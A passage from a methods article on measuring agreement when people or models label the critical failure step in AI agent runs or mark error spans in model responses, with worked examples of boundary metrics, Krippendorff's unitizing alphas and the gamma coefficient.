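Of the rater's 23 labels, three came before the largest fall, two matched it and 18 came after it, including ten after the point of no return. This rater tended to mark late steps, but other people may not. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, a study with one human rater can't measure agreement between people. The closest available comparison is with Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled the same pages under the same rules. The rater and the model named the same step in nine of the 30 failed runs, and both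 found no mistake in six others.

#### Limits of prefix values

Both agents in the study used open-weight Qwen models and the same software for running commands. Few tasks were suitable, because it's impossible to find where an agent lost its chance of success on a task it always or never solves. Of 150 tasks, the main agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Only 21 had the required two to six successes, and the 47 runs in the final analysis came from 18 of these. The second agent had 44 suitable tasks.

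A prefix value also depends on the agent. Suppose a different agent always questions its diagnosis after a failed test, so it still has a 0.50 chance of success after the bad edit at step 7. If it submitted the broken code anyway, its chance of success would fall most at step 12. Two people could study the same record, restart different agents and correctly report different critical steps.

The number of remaining steps also affects the result. In the main study, 31% of continuations failed because they ran out of steps. The researchers repeated part of the analysis for ten runs, with the full allowance of steps at every point. The largest fall stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. For the second agent, it moved later in all ten.

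A step that lowers an agent's chance of success isn't always a mistake. For example, a reasonable search can happen to lead the agent in the wrong direction. An agent can also make a careless error that doesn't affect its chance of success. A developer who wants to know when to restart an agent needs to find the steps that lowered its chance of success, whether or not they were mistakes. Someone who wants to train a model to reason carefully would probably want to penalise only the careless errors.

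The measured values were more useful than the labels for deciding when to restart. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting once a fresh attempt looked sufficiently better than continuing would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a model had named would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models also found mistakes in successful runs. The calculation favours the measured values because it assumes that a controller using them would never interrupt a run that would have succeeded. But when the researchers restarted the agent 240 times at the recommended points, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

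### One critical step or several

Naming one step is useful mainly for practical reasons. A program that restarts failed runs needs one point to return to, and a developer needs a first place to look. A full list of errors would be a poor guide, since Qi and colleagues found more than seven errors per run and the agents repaired most of them. Naming the earliest responsible step also keeps raters from blaming an agent again for the consequences of the same mistake.

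But some failures have more than one cause. Suppose an AI travel assistant books a flight for the wrong day and then a hotel in the wrong city. If raters imagine correcting one step and leaving everything else alone, neither mistake passes the test, because the other still ruins the trip. Under the Who&When definition, every step after a correction is assumed to go right, so the critical step is the flight booking. A developer who reads only that label won't learn about the hotel mistake.

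Yeh and colleagues dropped the single-correction test partly for this reason. They also point out that raters can't carry out the test, because raters don't know what the perfect action would have been and can't regenerate the rest of the run. Raters have to imagine both, and two careful raters may imagine them differently.

The strongest evidence for keeping several steps comes from MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) introduces it. Three experts independently reviewed every run and could mark as many steps as they liked, explaining for each what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

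| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a second expert also marked it only about 48% of the time. The paper attributes this to different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For instance, an expert who expects an agent to search the web first will mark the decision to write code as a mistake, while an expert who accepts starting with code will look for a mistake in the code.

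That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from simpler ones. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which perspective to take. Some of the disagreement could come from experts who were stricter than others, overlooked an error, or marked a different step in the same causal chain. If one expert marks the shop agent's diagnosis and another marks its rewrite, they may still agree about what went wrong. Comparing their written explanations would help distinguish such cases from real differences of opinion.

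MP-Bench keeps every marked step and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. This preserves minority views, but the number of votes reflects how obvious a mistake is as much as how important it is. All three experts would probably notice that the shop agent submitted code with a failing test, and perhaps only one would notice the wrong diagnosis at step 3. The ranking would put the submission first, although a developer might learn more from the misdiagnosis.

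In and colleagues also argue that language models are much better at this task than earlier benchmarks suggested. Their scoring gives partial credit for a ranking that resembles the experts'. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. The models did better than chance, but these scores aren't comparable with the 14.2% of steps that the best method identified correctly on Who&When, because the labels and scoring are both different.

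Marking several steps doesn't have to take much longer than marking one. The MP-Bench experts each spent about 24 minutes per run, compared with 27 minutes of expert time per run for Who&When, which used similar tasks and systems. The two projects may have counted their hours differently, but raters in both probably spent most of their time reading and understanding the run. A rater who has done that can mark every contributing step and then name the earliest. Researchers can later reduce the marked steps to one under whichever rule they need, but, as with first-error labels for reasoning traces, they can't recover the other steps from a single label.

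## Measuring agreement on boundaries and positions

When raters divide a text into units without gaps, the units depend only on where the raters cut. To measure agreement, a researcher first has to decide where cuts were possible. If every cut must fall between two sentences, a text of 13 sentences has 12 possible boundaries.

Suppose two raters divide such a text like this:

| | Boundaries after sentences | Resulting units |
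|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3, 6, 9 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–13 |
| Rater B | 3, 7, 9 | 1–3, 4–7, 8–9, 10–13 |

A and B both find four units, so Guetzkow's comparison of counts would show perfect agreement. But they share only two boundaries, and B puts the third boundary one sentence later than A does.

### Counting shared boundaries

Boundary F1 is twice the number of shared boundaries divided by the total number of boundaries the two raters placed. Here it is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. In the notebook trace, cutting at blank lines and at signal words each gave three steps, and so two boundaries, but the two methods shared only one boundary, so F1 is 0.5.

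Unlike F1, kappa corrects for chance agreement. It can be used here if each possible boundary counts as an item that both raters label "cut" or "no cut". A and B agree on 10 of the 12 items, so observed agreement is 0.833. Each rater cuts at a quarter of the positions, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.56.

Now suppose the text has 121 words and the researcher counts all 120 gaps between words as possible boundaries. The raters' cuts are the same as before, but kappa rises to 0.66.

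It rises because a lucky match now looks less likely. If B had placed three cuts at random among 12 positions, each would have had a 25% chance of matching one of A's. Among 120 positions, the chance is 2.5%. When both raters place the same number of boundaries, kappa is simply F1 corrected for these lucky matches:

(0.667 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.56

(0.667 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.66

As the number of positions that both raters leave blank grows, kappa approaches F1, which is 0.67 here. This follows from the version of kappa's formula in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*.

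The number of positions to count depends on the instructions. If raters may cut only between sentences, the other 108 gaps between words were not options, and 0.56 is the figure to report. If raters may also cut inside sentences, as Lee and colleagues' rule for reasoning traces allows, 12 positions are too few, but 120 are probably too many, since nobody would cut between "20%" and "of 74". Counting only the places where a clause ends would give a more realistic estimate of chance agreement.

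### Giving credit for near misses

F1 and kappa give no credit for how close B's cut after sentence 7 is to A's cut after sentence 6. Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, points out that people who divide texts often agree on roughly where a unit ends but not on the exact position. Several measures therefore give partial credit for a near miss.

Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on what the units are for. Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, note that boundaries a few sentences off are good enough for a search engine, while a program that separates news stories needs exact ones. In grading, a small shift can change which unit fails. If sentence 7 contains the only error, A will fail the third unit and B the second, although they agree about what is wrong.

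#### Pk

Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty introduced Pk to test programs that divide text by topic. As Pevzner and Hearst describe it, one division serves as the reference, and the window length k is half the average length of its units. The researcher pairs each sentence with the one k places later and checks whether each division puts both in the same unit. Pk is the share of pairs on which the two divisions differ, so 0 means perfect agreement.

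With A as the reference, the units average 3.25 sentences. Half of that rounds to 2, so Pk compares sentences that are two apart. This gives 11 pairs, from sentences 1 and 3 to sentences 11 and 13. Only A separates sentences 5 and 7, and only B separates sentences 7 and 9, so the raters differ on two pairs and Pk is 2/11, or 0.18.

#### WindowDiff

Pevzner and Hearst proposed WindowDiff as a replacement. It uses the same windows but compares the number of boundaries inside each one:

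WindowDiff = (windows in which the two counts differ) / (N − k)

N is the number of sentences. The result for A and B is again 2/11, or 0.18.

If the window is one sentence longer (k = 3), Pk falls to 0.10 and WindowDiff rises to 0.20. They differ because of the window from sentence 7 to sentence 10, where A has one boundary and B has two. Each rater puts sentences 7 and 10 in different units, so Pk records no error, but WindowDiff records one because the number of boundaries differs.

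#### Boundary Similarity

Fournier's measure has no window. It pairs up the two raters' boundaries and sorts them into matches, near misses and boundaries without a partner:

Boundary Similarity = 1 − (unpaired + weighted near misses) / (unpaired + near misses + matches)

A and B have two matches and one near miss. If a near miss between neighbouring positions counts as half an error, the agreement score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

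The paper is inconsistent about that half point. Its printed formula for the weight would count a full point against neighbouring positions, which would lower the result to 0.67. But the text describes a different fraction, and the worked examples can be reproduced only with half a point. Anyone who uses software for this measure should test it on a small example first.

### How the measures treat different mistakes

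In the table below, A's boundaries stay the same and B's change. Higher is better for F1, kappa and Boundary Similarity, and lower is better for Pk and WindowDiff. The window length is 2.

| B's boundaries | F1 | Kappa | Pk | WindowDiff | Boundary Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 9 (near miss) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 3, 9 (one missing) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
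| 3, 6, 7, 9 (one extra) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The near miss has the lowest F1 and kappa of the three divisions but the highest Boundary Similarity. All three have the same WindowDiff score. Fournier also found, using an 11-line passage from Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", that a near miss, a missing boundary and an extra one had the same WindowDiff score but three different Boundary Similarity scores.

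Steps in a reasoning trace are often only a few sentences long, so WindowDiff may penalize a near miss as heavily as a missing boundary. A boundary that is off by e sentences usually affects 2e windows, while a missing boundary affects k windows, where k is the window size. With k = 2, a boundary that is one sentence off is penalized as much as a missing one. It is penalized less only when k is at least 3, which requires units of about five sentences or more. Pevzner and Hearst tested their measure on units that averaged 25 items, where a near miss is penalized much less than a missing boundary.

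In Pevzner and Hearst's analysis, Pk and WindowDiff both penalize a near miss by 2e windows. James describes WindowDiff as more forgiving of slightly shifted boundaries, but this holds only relative to other mistakes, because WindowDiff penalizes an extra boundary close to a real one more than Pk does. In the 13-sentence example with k = 3, WindowDiff gives the larger penalty.

A more serious problem is that Pk penalizes extra boundaries less than missing ones. In simulations with 1,000 units of 15 to 35 items, Pevzner and Hearst removed each boundary with a probability of 50%, which gave a Pk of 0.245. When they instead added a false boundary to each unit with the same probability, Pk was only 0.122. WindowDiff gave 0.245 for the missing boundaries and 0.240 for the false ones. This matters when comparing two raters, because neither is the reference. A boundary that only rater B marked is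 extra if A is treated as the reference and missing if B is, and Pk can penalize it differently in each case.

WindowDiff, however, favours divisions with few boundaries. With A as the reference, a rater who makes no cuts scores 0.55, and one who cuts after every sentence scores 1.00, the worst possible score. On Pk, these raters score 0.55 and 0.45. Fournier found signs of this bias when testing three programs that divide a novel by topic. All three scored better than random division on WindowDiff. But two of them missed so many boundaries that they scored only 0.29 and 0.25 on Boundary Similarity, against 0.26 for random division.

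### The choice of window

Because k comes from the reference, swapping the raters can change the result. In the last row of the table, A's units give a window of 2 and a WindowDiff of 0.18. B's five units average 2.6 sentences, so with B as the reference the window shrinks to 1 and WindowDiff falls to 0.08. Fournier concludes that neither Pk nor WindowDiff is suitable for calculating agreement between raters. Using one window length for the whole project would make WindowDiff the same whichever rater is the reference, but wouldn't fix its other faults.

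Fournier also notes that the original papers don't say how to round k, and that errors near the start or end of a text count less because fewer windows cover them. In the example, an extra boundary after sentence 12 affects one window, while one after sentence 11 affects two.

Boundary Similarity avoids these problems, but users must instead choose how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as a near miss. Fournier allows only neighbouring positions in the small examples. A wider limit gives more credit but could also pair boundaries that raters placed for unrelated reasons.

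### Correcting for chance

Of the measures described so far, only kappa corrects for chance. Mathet and colleagues consider the lack of this correction the most serious weakness of WindowDiff and similar measures for comparing raters. It also makes raw values hard to interpret. James points out that F1, Pk, WindowDiff and Boundary Similarity have no standard scale for what counts as good agreement.

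One solution is to calculate the score that randomly placed boundaries would get. Each random score in the table below is an average over every possible placement of B's three boundaries among the 12 positions, with A's boundaries held fixed. The last column gives the difference between A and B's actual score and the random score, as a share of the difference between a perfect score and the random score.

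| Measure | A and B | Random cuts | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary F1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Pk | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| WindowDiff | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Boundary Similarity | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The same two raters score anywhere from 0.56 to 0.75 depending on the measure, so two projects can compare their agreement on boundaries only if they used the same one. The random model also overstates the raters' agreement, because real raters avoid one-sentence units even when they have no idea where the topic changes. Shuffling the order of B's own units would be a stricter test.

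To correct for chance, Fournier uses the average Boundary Similarity as the observed agreement in a multi-rater version of Scott's pi. The correction works badly with an older measure, Segmentation Similarity, which divides the number of differences by the number of possible boundaries and subtracts the result from 1. For A and B that gives 1 − 1/12, or 0.92, mostly because both left the same eight positions blank.

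On existing data, agreement was much lower with Boundary Similarity than with the older measure. When seven people divided a magazine article into topics, their corrected agreement was 0.76 with the older measure and 0.44 with Boundary Similarity. For five groups of students who divided chapters of *The Moonstone*, it was 0.83 to 0.94 with the older measure and 0.18 to 0.40 with Boundary Similarity.

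Fournier trusts the lower figures, partly because the students differed greatly in how often they placed a boundary. The groups read different chapters, so the text may explain some of that difference. The simulations are more convincing because the older measure still showed high agreement when the divisions were random, while Boundary Similarity showed little.

With three or more raters, averaging the agreement over all pairs of raters avoids two problems with comparing each rater to the boundaries that most of them chose. Fournier cites a warning by Isard and Carletta that comparing raters to the majority guarantees at least 50% agreement. Researchers have also disagreed about what a majority is, and two researchers accepted a boundary if three of seven people had marked it.

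### When each rater marks one position

A rater who looks for the first wrong step in a trace, or the critical step in an agent run, marks a single position. Suppose two raters do this for four runs of 100 steps each.

| Run | Rater A | Rater B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 4 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

They match exactly in 25% of runs and come within three steps of each other in 75%.

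#### Exact matches

Correcting exact matches for chance makes little difference if the raters' choices are spread over many steps. Two raters who choose at random among 100 steps will match 1% of the time. If the real raters match in half of all runs, kappa is (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 0.495. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* uses this reasoning to report observed agreement as kappa for a scheme with many categories.

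Even when runs have many steps, chance agreement can be high if the raters' choices cluster on a few of them. If each rater marks the last step in 60% of runs, they will match by chance at least 36% of the time. With the other choices spread evenly, an observed agreement of 50% gives a kappa of only 0.22. The human rater in Shen and colleagues' study tended to mark late steps, so such clustering could easily happen in practice. Researchers should check where the labels fall before they leave out the correction for chance.

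#### Matches within a few steps

A tolerance is useful if developers use the label to decide where to start reading, since someone who opens the run at step 60 will probably notice a fault at step 63. But agreement within a fixed tolerance is more likely to happen by chance in a shorter run. In a run of n ≥ 4 steps, two random choices fall within three steps of each other with probability (7n − 12) / n².

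| Steps in the run | Within three steps by chance | Corrected value if raters reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.68 |

Agreement of 70% is only slightly better than guessing in a run of 10 steps, but in a run of 100 steps it means the raters usually found the same part of the run. A project with runs of different lengths should report results separately for short and long runs, or calculate chance agreement for each run.

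Setting the tolerance at 10% of the run's length makes chance agreement more similar across short and long runs, at 28% for 10 steps and 20% for 100. But a developer would then have to search up to ten steps on either side of the label in a 100-step run.

Steps that are close together may also have different roles in the failure. In the shop run, the agent broke the postcode lookup at step 7 and a test failed at step 9. With a tolerance of three steps, a rater who marks the cause at step 7 would count as agreeing with one who marks the symptom at step 9. A rater who marks step 3 would count as disagreeing with one who marks step 7, though both steps belong to the same causal chain.

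#### Alpha with a distance function

A tolerance of three steps treats a distance of four steps the same as a distance of 40. Alpha can account for the size of a disagreement through a distance function, a rule for how much each gap between two labels counts. James gives the squared difference as an example. For the four runs above, alpha is 0.72 with squared differences and 0.65 with plain differences. If B had marked step 86 in the fourth run instead of step 50, alpha with squared differences would rise above 0.99, but the share within three steps would still be 75%.

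Alpha can greatly overstate agreement when runs differ in length. Suppose half the runs have 10 steps and half have 100, and both raters choose steps at random. Their labels will always be close together in the short runs, and labels above 10 will come only from the long runs. Alpha is calculated by comparing the distances between labels within each run with the distances between labels across the whole collection, so the difference in run length raises it. With squared differences and many runs, the random raters would get an alpha of about 0.55.

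Dividing each step number by the length of its run brings that figure close to zero. It also changes what the distance means, since one step in a short run counts as much as ten steps in a run ten times as long. If the number of steps matters, researchers can keep the original step numbers and calculate the expected distance separately for each run.

Alpha also needs a rule for raters who find no fault, because the distance between "none" and a position such as step 40 is undefined. A report is clearer if it first gives how often raters agree that a run contains a fault, and then how close their positions are in the runs where both marked one.

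### Which measure to use

When two people divide a sample of responses or traces into units, boundary F1 and kappa are a good start because anyone can check them by hand. If many of the disagreements are near misses, Boundary Similarity shows how much they affect agreement.

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many boundaries do the raters share? | Boundary F1 | How many each rater placed |
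| Do they share more than chance would produce? | Boundary kappa | Which positions count as possible boundaries |
| How similar are the divisions if small shifts matter less? | Boundary Similarity | The limit and cost of a near miss, and the score for random cuts |
| How does a program compare with older results on the same reference? | Pk or WindowDiff, whichever the older work used | The window length and how it was rounded |
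| Do raters choose the same step? | Exact match, with kappa if choices cluster | Where in the runs the labels fall |
| Would one rater's label lead a reader to the other's? | Match within k steps | The chance rate for each run length |
| How far apart are the raters' choices? | Alpha with a distance function | The function, and how it handles runs of different lengths |

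## Measuring agreement on marked passages and their labels

Raters who mark passages can disagree in more ways than raters who only place boundaries. One may miss a passage, start it a word later, mark one passage where the other marks two, or choose a different label. Here is an invented response in which two raters looked for errors:

The bridge opened in 1931 after twelve years of work. Its chief designer was an Italian engineer who later won a medal for it. About nine thousand cars cross it every day.

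| Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|
| "1931": false | "1931": false |
| "an Italian engineer who later won a medal for it": false | "an Italian engineer": false |
| | "who later won a medal for it": unsupported |
| "crosses": grammar | |

Each rater marked three passages, but they didn't find the same three errors.

### Exact and overlapping matches

F1 works here as it does for boundaries, except that it counts the passages both raters marked instead of the cuts they both made. The score depends on the rule for deciding when two raters have marked the same passage.

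| What counts as a match | F1 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Same first and last word | 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33 | Whether the raters nearly agreed |
| Any overlap, each passage used once | 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67 | How much the passages overlap |
| Any overlap, passages used repeatedly | 0.80 | Whether one rater split the other's passage |
| Each word that both marked | 2 × 11 / 23 = 0.96 | How many errors each rater found |

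Exact matching penalizes small differences heavily. If B marks "Italian engineer" and A marks "an Italian engineer", both passages go unmatched, which lowers the score more than if B had marked nothing. Overlap matching is too lenient. A rater who highlights the full response as one error overlaps with every passage the other rater marked, and scores 1.00 if a passage can be matched more than once. Counting words lets long passages dominate the score, so B's failure to notice "crosses" barely affects it.

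None of these versions uses the labels. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of errors in summaries, reports a "soft" F1, which requires only that matched passages overlap, and a "hard" F1, which also requires the same error type. Comparing the two shows how much of the disagreement comes from labels. In the bridge example, hard F1 is 0.67 if A's long passage is paired with "an Italian engineer". It is 0.33 if the software pairs that passage with the medal clause, which shares more words with it but has a different label. A report therefore needs to give the pairing rule as well as the score.

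Agreement on real errors can be very low. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marking on long web texts agreed with an F1 of 0.36 for overlapping spans and 0.28 for overlapping characters. The best of four language models agreed with the human rounds almost as well, at 0.33 and 0.25. People also rarely agreed on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of at most 0.18.

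### Why kappa on separate words fails

One way to correct for chance is to treat every word as an item, give it the label of its passage or "unmarked", and compute kappa. The two raters agree on 24 of the 32 words in the bridge response, which gives a kappa of 0.54. If we ignore the labels and count each word only as marked or unmarked, kappa is 0.93.

Mathet and colleagues describe four problems with this method:

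- **Adjacent passages merge.** Suppose B had labelled both parts of the engineer passage "false". Every word in it would match, and kappa couldn't show that A counted one error and B two.
- **A missed passage can cost the same as a slight shift.** B missed "crosses", so the raters disagree on one word. If B had marked "crosses" but left "an" out of the engineer passage, they would also disagree on one word. The first is a missed error and the second hardly matters.
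- **Raters get credit for unmarked text.** Adding 100 correct words that neither rater marks would raise the kappa with labels from 0.54 to 0.63.
- **Passages can't overlap.** Each word holds only one label.

The first two problems matter most for grading, because the number of separate errors often determines the score.

### Krippendorff's coefficients for unitizing

Krippendorff offers a family of chance-corrected coefficients for this task. He writes the main ones as Uα, uα, |uα and cuα. These symbols are easy to confuse, so we call the coefficients whole-unit alpha, whole-text alpha, marking alpha and label alpha, respectively.

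Whole-unit alpha (Uα) compares each passage with the passages it overlaps. The difference between two overlapping passages is the length that only one of them covers, plus the length of the overlap if their labels differ. A passage that falls entirely in the other rater's unmarked text counts as a difference of twice its length. Text that neither rater marked doesn't count.

In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark a text of length 76. Between them they mark nine passages, which form five comparisons.

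| One observer | The other observer | Overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 15, label 1 | Length 15, label 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Length 15, label 1 | Length 13, label 3 | 5 | 10 + 8 + 5 = 23 |
| Length 10, label 2 | Length 5, label 1 | 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Length 3, label 5 | Nothing | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Length 5, label 4 | Length 5, label 4 | 5 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average difference, 39 / 5 = 7.8.

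The expected disagreement ignores where the passages are and who marked them. It pairs each of the nine passages with the other eight and asks how different they would be, on average, if one slid past the other. For passages of length a and b, the answer is:

(a² + b² + ab × d) / (a + b)

Here d is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. Passages of length 4 and 6 would differ by 5.2 on average with the same label and by 7.6 with different labels. Krippendorff adds up the top of this fraction over all 72 ordered pairs, does the same for the bottom, and divides: 20,966 / 1,376 = 15.24. Whole-unit alpha is then:

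1 − 7.8 / 15.24 = 0.488

Leaving labels out of the calculation gives an agreement of 0.515, so labels account for little of the disagreement. If the labels are points on a 1-to-5 scale, agreement rises to 0.616, because the mismatched labels in the example are close together.

#### What the other coefficients compare

The remaining coefficients add up the lengths of stretches of text instead of comparing whole passages. In the example, the two observers marked 30 positions in common, both skipped 20, and only one marked the other 26. They gave the same label to 20 of the 30 positions they both marked.

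| Coefficient | Value | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-unit alpha | 0.488 | Marked passages and their labels | Text that nobody marked |
| Whole-text alpha | 0.343 | The label or lack of one at every position | Whether a stretch is one passage or several |
| Marking alpha | 0.337 | Marked against unmarked text | Labels, and whether a stretch is one passage or several |
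| Label alpha | 0.459 | Labels on text that both marked | Everything that only one observer marked |

A project manager could use whole-unit alpha to judge whether the raters' marks are interchangeable. Whole-text alpha is more useful if the project's score is a share of the text, such as the percentage of a response that contains false statements. The manager could use marking alpha to test the rules for what to mark, and label alpha to test the label definitions.

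Both the rules and the definitions would need work, and Krippendorff says that agreement this low would fail any standard. But the gap between 0.337 and 0.459 isn't a precise measure of which problem is worse, because the two coefficients have different chance baselines.

A report of label alpha should also state how much text it covers. In this example, it covers 60 of the 152 positions across both observers' copies of the text, or 39% (Krippendorff prints 29%). If raters seldom marked the same passages, label alpha could be high for the few they both marked, while most of the labels remained untested.

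Only whole-unit alpha detects splitting. Suppose one rater marks 20 words as a single error and another marks the same words as two adjacent ten-word errors with the same label. Whole-unit alpha records a difference of 10 for each of the two overlaps. The other three record no disagreement, and missing such splits is also one of the main faults of kappa on words.

### Three experts and one conversation

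In *Inter-annotator agreement in spoken language annotation*, Pons Bordería and Pascual Aliaga applied the coefficients to a real task. Three trained linguists divided a 19-minute Spanish conversation into "subacts", the smallest units of information in a scheme called Val.Es.Co., and labelled each one. Some subacts carry content, while others are procedural, such as "well" or "you know?", which organize the talk or express an attitude. The linguists had to decide where each unit began and ended and which label to give it, as do people who mark errors in a model's response.

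The three counts were 1,331, 1,339 and 1,325 units. Pons Bordería and Pascual Aliaga call this similarity a positive signal, though different divisions can produce equal counts. They then calculated three of Krippendorff's coefficients with different sets of labels.

| Labels | Whole-text alpha | Marking alpha | Label alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content or procedural | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| The same, plus two for fragments | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
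| Six main types | 0.680 | 0.807 | 0.589 |
| The same, plus four for fragments | 0.679 | 0.853 | 0.555 |

The experts could easily tell content from procedural words, but agreed much less on the detailed types. A version of label alpha for individual labels shows where they had trouble, and so which definitions to rewrite first. With six types, it was 0.853 for words that express a speaker's attitude, but only 0.286 for subordinate content and 0.184 for topics placed apart from the main statement.

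The high marking alpha shows mainly that the experts agreed on when someone was talking. They had to divide all the speech into units, so the unmarked stretches were mostly pauses and silences. The alpha is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on boundaries than Pons Bordería and Pascual Aliaga take it to be.

In one passage, a speaker says "look" and then "the consequences!" One expert marked this as two units and the other two experts marked it as one, all with the same broad label. Marking alpha would count at most the short pause between the two phrases as disagreement. Whole-unit alpha would have measured this kind of disagreement, but the study doesn't report it.

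Marking alpha also changes when the researchers leave fragments out, even though nobody moved a boundary. If one expert labels a passage a fragment and another labels it a complete unit, removing fragments creates a gap in only the first expert's record. Marking alpha is 0.853 in both rows that include every type of unit, as expected for a measure that ignores labels.

A bigger limitation is that the coefficients can't handle units that overlap in time. People in the conversation often spoke at once, so the researchers had to remove 1,219 of the 3,995 units (30.5%), including 85% of those labelled as residual fragments. The results therefore underrepresent overlapping speech and residual fragments. Analysing each speaker separately would probably have kept many of the removed units.

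### How gamma pairs passages before comparing them

Mathet and colleagues designed gamma for tasks in which raters find and label passages, including overlapping ones. It matches one rater's passages to the other's, then measures how much the matched passages differ.

#### The cost of a pair

Every possible pair has a cost for position and a cost for its labels. The position cost is:

((distance between starts + distance between ends) / (sum of the two lengths))²

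A's ten-word engineer passage and B's "an Italian engineer" start at the same word and end seven words apart, so the position penalty is (7 / 13)², or 0.29. With plain categories, the label penalty is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, although researchers can set lower penalties for similar labels. An unpaired passage gets a penalty of 1.

| Pair | Position | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
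| "1931" and "1931" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's long passage and "an Italian engineer" | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| A's long passage and "who later won a medal for it" | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |

The penalty for a difference in position depends on passage length, so moving a boundary by one word matters more in a short passage than in a long one. Two passages can be paired without overlapping. In Mathet and colleagues' example, "Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)", one person might mark the name and another the abbreviation, both meaning the same company.

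However, gamma won't pair short marks that are too far apart. In "it has more people than Sydney", gamma could pair "more" with the whole clause at a penalty of 0.51. It wouldn't pair "more" with "Sydney", because the penalty would be 9, compared with only 2 for leaving both unpaired. Two raters who marked those words would count as finding different errors, even if both meant that Sydney has more people.

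#### The cheapest alignment

Each passage can belong to only one pair, so gamma looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total cost over the full text. A's long passage has three options:

- Pair it with "an Italian engineer" and leave the medal clause alone: 0.29 + 1 = 1.29
- Pair it with the medal clause and leave "an Italian engineer" alone: 1.03 + 1 = 2.03
- Leave all three passages alone: 3

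The first adds the least disorder. "1931" adds none and A's unpaired "crosses" adds 1, for a total of 2.29. Gamma divides this total by the average number of passages per rater, which is three, giving an observed disorder of 0.76.

With more raters, gamma forms groups containing at most one passage from each rater and averages the dissimilarities within each group. The number of possible alignments grows very quickly, but software can rule out most of the groups with high dissimilarity in advance. Mathet and colleagues report that a laptop found the best alignment for three raters with 100 passages each in under a second.

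#### The random baseline

To estimate how much disagreement to expect by chance, gamma creates random versions of the raters' marks and finds the alignment with the least disagreement for each. If there is only one text, it cuts a rater's record at a random point and swaps the two parts. This moves the marks while largely preserving their lengths and the gaps between them. With several texts, it can instead combine one rater's marks on one text with another rater's marks on a different text.

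A simplified version for the bridge response keeps A's marks still and moves B's along by every possible number of words, returning to the start when they reach the end. The average disorder is 1.40, so:

gamma = 1 − 0.76 / 1.40 = 0.46

The software estimates the expected disorder from a random sample, so its result can vary slightly between runs. The default target is an estimate within 2%, with 95% confidence.

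### Agreement on labels alone

A low gamma can come from missed passages, poor boundaries or different labels. *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization* (Mathet, 2017) introduces gamma-cat, which measures agreement on the labels alone. It averages how much the labels differ within the pairs used to compute gamma, giving less weight to pairs whose positions match poorly. It ignores unpaired passages and corrects for chance as gamma does. Another version measures agreement on each label separately.

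Unlike label alpha, gamma-cat gives short passages as much weight as long ones. In Mathet's example, two people marking names in a text agree on the label for "Barack Hussein Obama II" but disagree on "Obama". Counting passages gives 50% agreement, while counting words gives 80% because the first name is four times as long. Length is also a poor guide to the importance of many errors in model responses, since one wrong digit in a dose can matter more than a clumsy sentence.

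The two coefficients can differ widely. In one of Mathet's examples with three raters, gamma-cat is 0.36 and label alpha is 0.08. The gap is much larger for the bridge response. Both pairs matched under gamma have the label "false", so gamma-cat is a perfect 1. But A and B chose different labels for seven of the 11 words they both marked, and label alpha is roughly zero.

Gamma-cat doesn't count this disagreement because gamma already used the labels to pair the passages. It matched A's long passage with the part that B also called false, which left the medal clause unpaired and treated as a passage that A had missed. That interpretation is possible, but A did mark those words and called them false. Mathet defends using labels in the alignment, arguing that two passages are more likely to refer to the same thing if both their positions and labels match. But raters who split passages differently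 can then appear to agree on labels more than they do. Printing the pairs and the unpaired passages makes such cases easy to spot.

### How the measures compare

The two raters' marks on the bridge response produce a wide range of scores.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact F1 | 0.33 |
| Whole-unit alpha | 0.41 |
| Gamma | 0.46 |
| Kappa on words, with labels | 0.54 |
| Whole-text alpha | 0.55 |
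| Overlap F1, each passage used once | 0.67 |
| Kappa on words, marked or unmarked | 0.93 |
| Marking alpha | 0.94 |
| F1 on words | 0.96 |

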